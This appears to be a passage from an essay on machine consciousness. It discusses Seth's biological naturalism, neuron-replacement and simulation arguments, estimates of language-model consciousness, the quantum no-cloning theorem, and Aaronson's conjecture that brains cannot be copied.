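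Seth explains more fully what might be missing. He defends *biological naturalism*, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. His argument starts from the theory that we perceive things by predicting the signals from our senses and correcting the predictions when they are wrong. Some of these predictions are about the inside of the body, and their main purpose is to keep us alive by controlling things like blood pressure. Seth thinks emotions and the sense of being a self come from these bodily predictions. Cells also constantly rebuild the material they are made of, which computers don't do, and he suggests that experience may depend on this process.

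Seth uses the same biology to criticise a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with silicon chips that respond identically. The person would behave as before, so it seems strange to suppose that their experience would fade. He replies that such chips may be impossible to make. Nitric oxide, for instance, carries signals by drifting freely through cell membranes, so a chip would have to detect it at an enormous number of places. Some spikes also seem to help keep a neuron alive by protecting it from a build-up of harmful chemicals.

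These are good reasons to doubt that anyone could swap neurons for chips, but not to doubt that a computer could simulate a whole brain, including the nitric oxide and the harmful chemicals. Seth accepts that we can simulate any mechanism, though he warns that some simulations may be wildly inaccurate. He rejects the strongest form of the physical Church–Turing thesis and thinks some kinds of biological intelligence may never be adequately simulated. But his main point is that simulating something doesn't always produce it, just as "nothing gets wet in a weather forecasting computer".

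Some simulations do produce the real thing. A simulated calculator that adds 2 and 3 has really added them. The question is whether experience is more like addition or more like rain, which isn't actually wet when simulated. Seth points out that anyone who objects that a simulated person would get wet in simulated rain is already assuming that a simulated person can feel something.

He also quotes the journalist Oshan Jarrow's warning that if we keep assuming an answer without re-examining it, the question starts to disappear. The warning fairly applies to anyone who moves from "a computer could simulate a brain" to "the simulation would be conscious" without an argument. Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth, combined evidence about current language models with different assumptions about what consciousness depends on. The probability that the models can be conscious ranged from below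 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumption.

Kleiner argues in *Defining Biological Naturalism* that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living things, in which case they can't explain why only living things would be conscious. But Seth's biological naturalism shows that someone can doubt that computers are conscious without invoking quantum physics. Metabolism is chemistry, and a defender of the quantum-mind argument would still need to show that some part of it is uncomputable or depends on entanglement.

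### Brains that nobody can copy

Aaronson has suggested a way brains might differ from computers. We can copy a program, rerun it from the same starting point and move it to another machine, but nobody knows how to do any of these things with a brain. Future technology might be able to make a good enough copy if that required recording only the connections between neurons and their strengths, but copying would be physically impossible if it required the brain's exact quantum state.

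No process can copy an unknown quantum state, a result called the *no-cloning theorem*. Suppose a machine could copy $|0\rangle$ to give $|00\rangle$, and $|1\rangle$ to give $|11\rangle$. In quantum mechanics, a process acts on each part of a superposition as it would on that part alone, so the machine would turn $(|0\rangle+|1\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$ into the entangled state $(|00\rangle+|11\rangle)/\sqrt{2}$. Two separate copies of the original would instead be in the state $(|00\rangle+|01\rangle+|10\rangle+|11\rangle)/2$.

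Aaronson is interested in this because copying makes consciousness puzzling. If a computer runs the same program three times to guard against errors, are there three conscious minds? If we could scan you, send the data to Mars and build a new body there, should we painlessly kill the original? These questions wouldn't arise for a mind that nobody could copy. He suggests that a conscious system may have to carry out the right computations and also keep amplifying microscopic details that nothing has measured or recorded since the early universe, until those details affect what it does.

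In *My podcast with Dan Faggella*, Aaronson locates human specialness, "such as it is", in the possibility that nobody can clone, predict or rewind our minds, while criticising what he calls "meat chauvinism". This is a conjecture about physical facts that experiments could test, unlike the arguments from Gödel's theorem, which exempt humans without support. It also extends beyond humans, since mice might be impossible to copy for the same reason. The weather may amplify microscopic details too, so having this property can't be enough for consciousness. Aaronson proposes it only as something consciousness might require.

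Aaronson's conjecture is compatible with the default view, and he accepts the physical Church–Turing thesis. A program can simulate a shuffled pack of cards without being given the order of any particular pack. Similarly, a program might behave as a brain like yours could behave, even if nobody could ever find out enough about your brain to make the program behave exactly like you. The conjecture therefore concerns copying, personal identity and experience, and doesn't require anything uncomputable.

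Whether he is right depends on how much detail a copy would need. Researchers might one day record only the connections and strengths of an animal's synapses and build a simulation from that record. If the simulation behaved almost exactly as the animal did in the same situations, unclonable quantum details would have little influence on the animal's behaviour. If it matched the animal only after they added finer detail, they would learn how fine a record must be to capture the animal's individuality.
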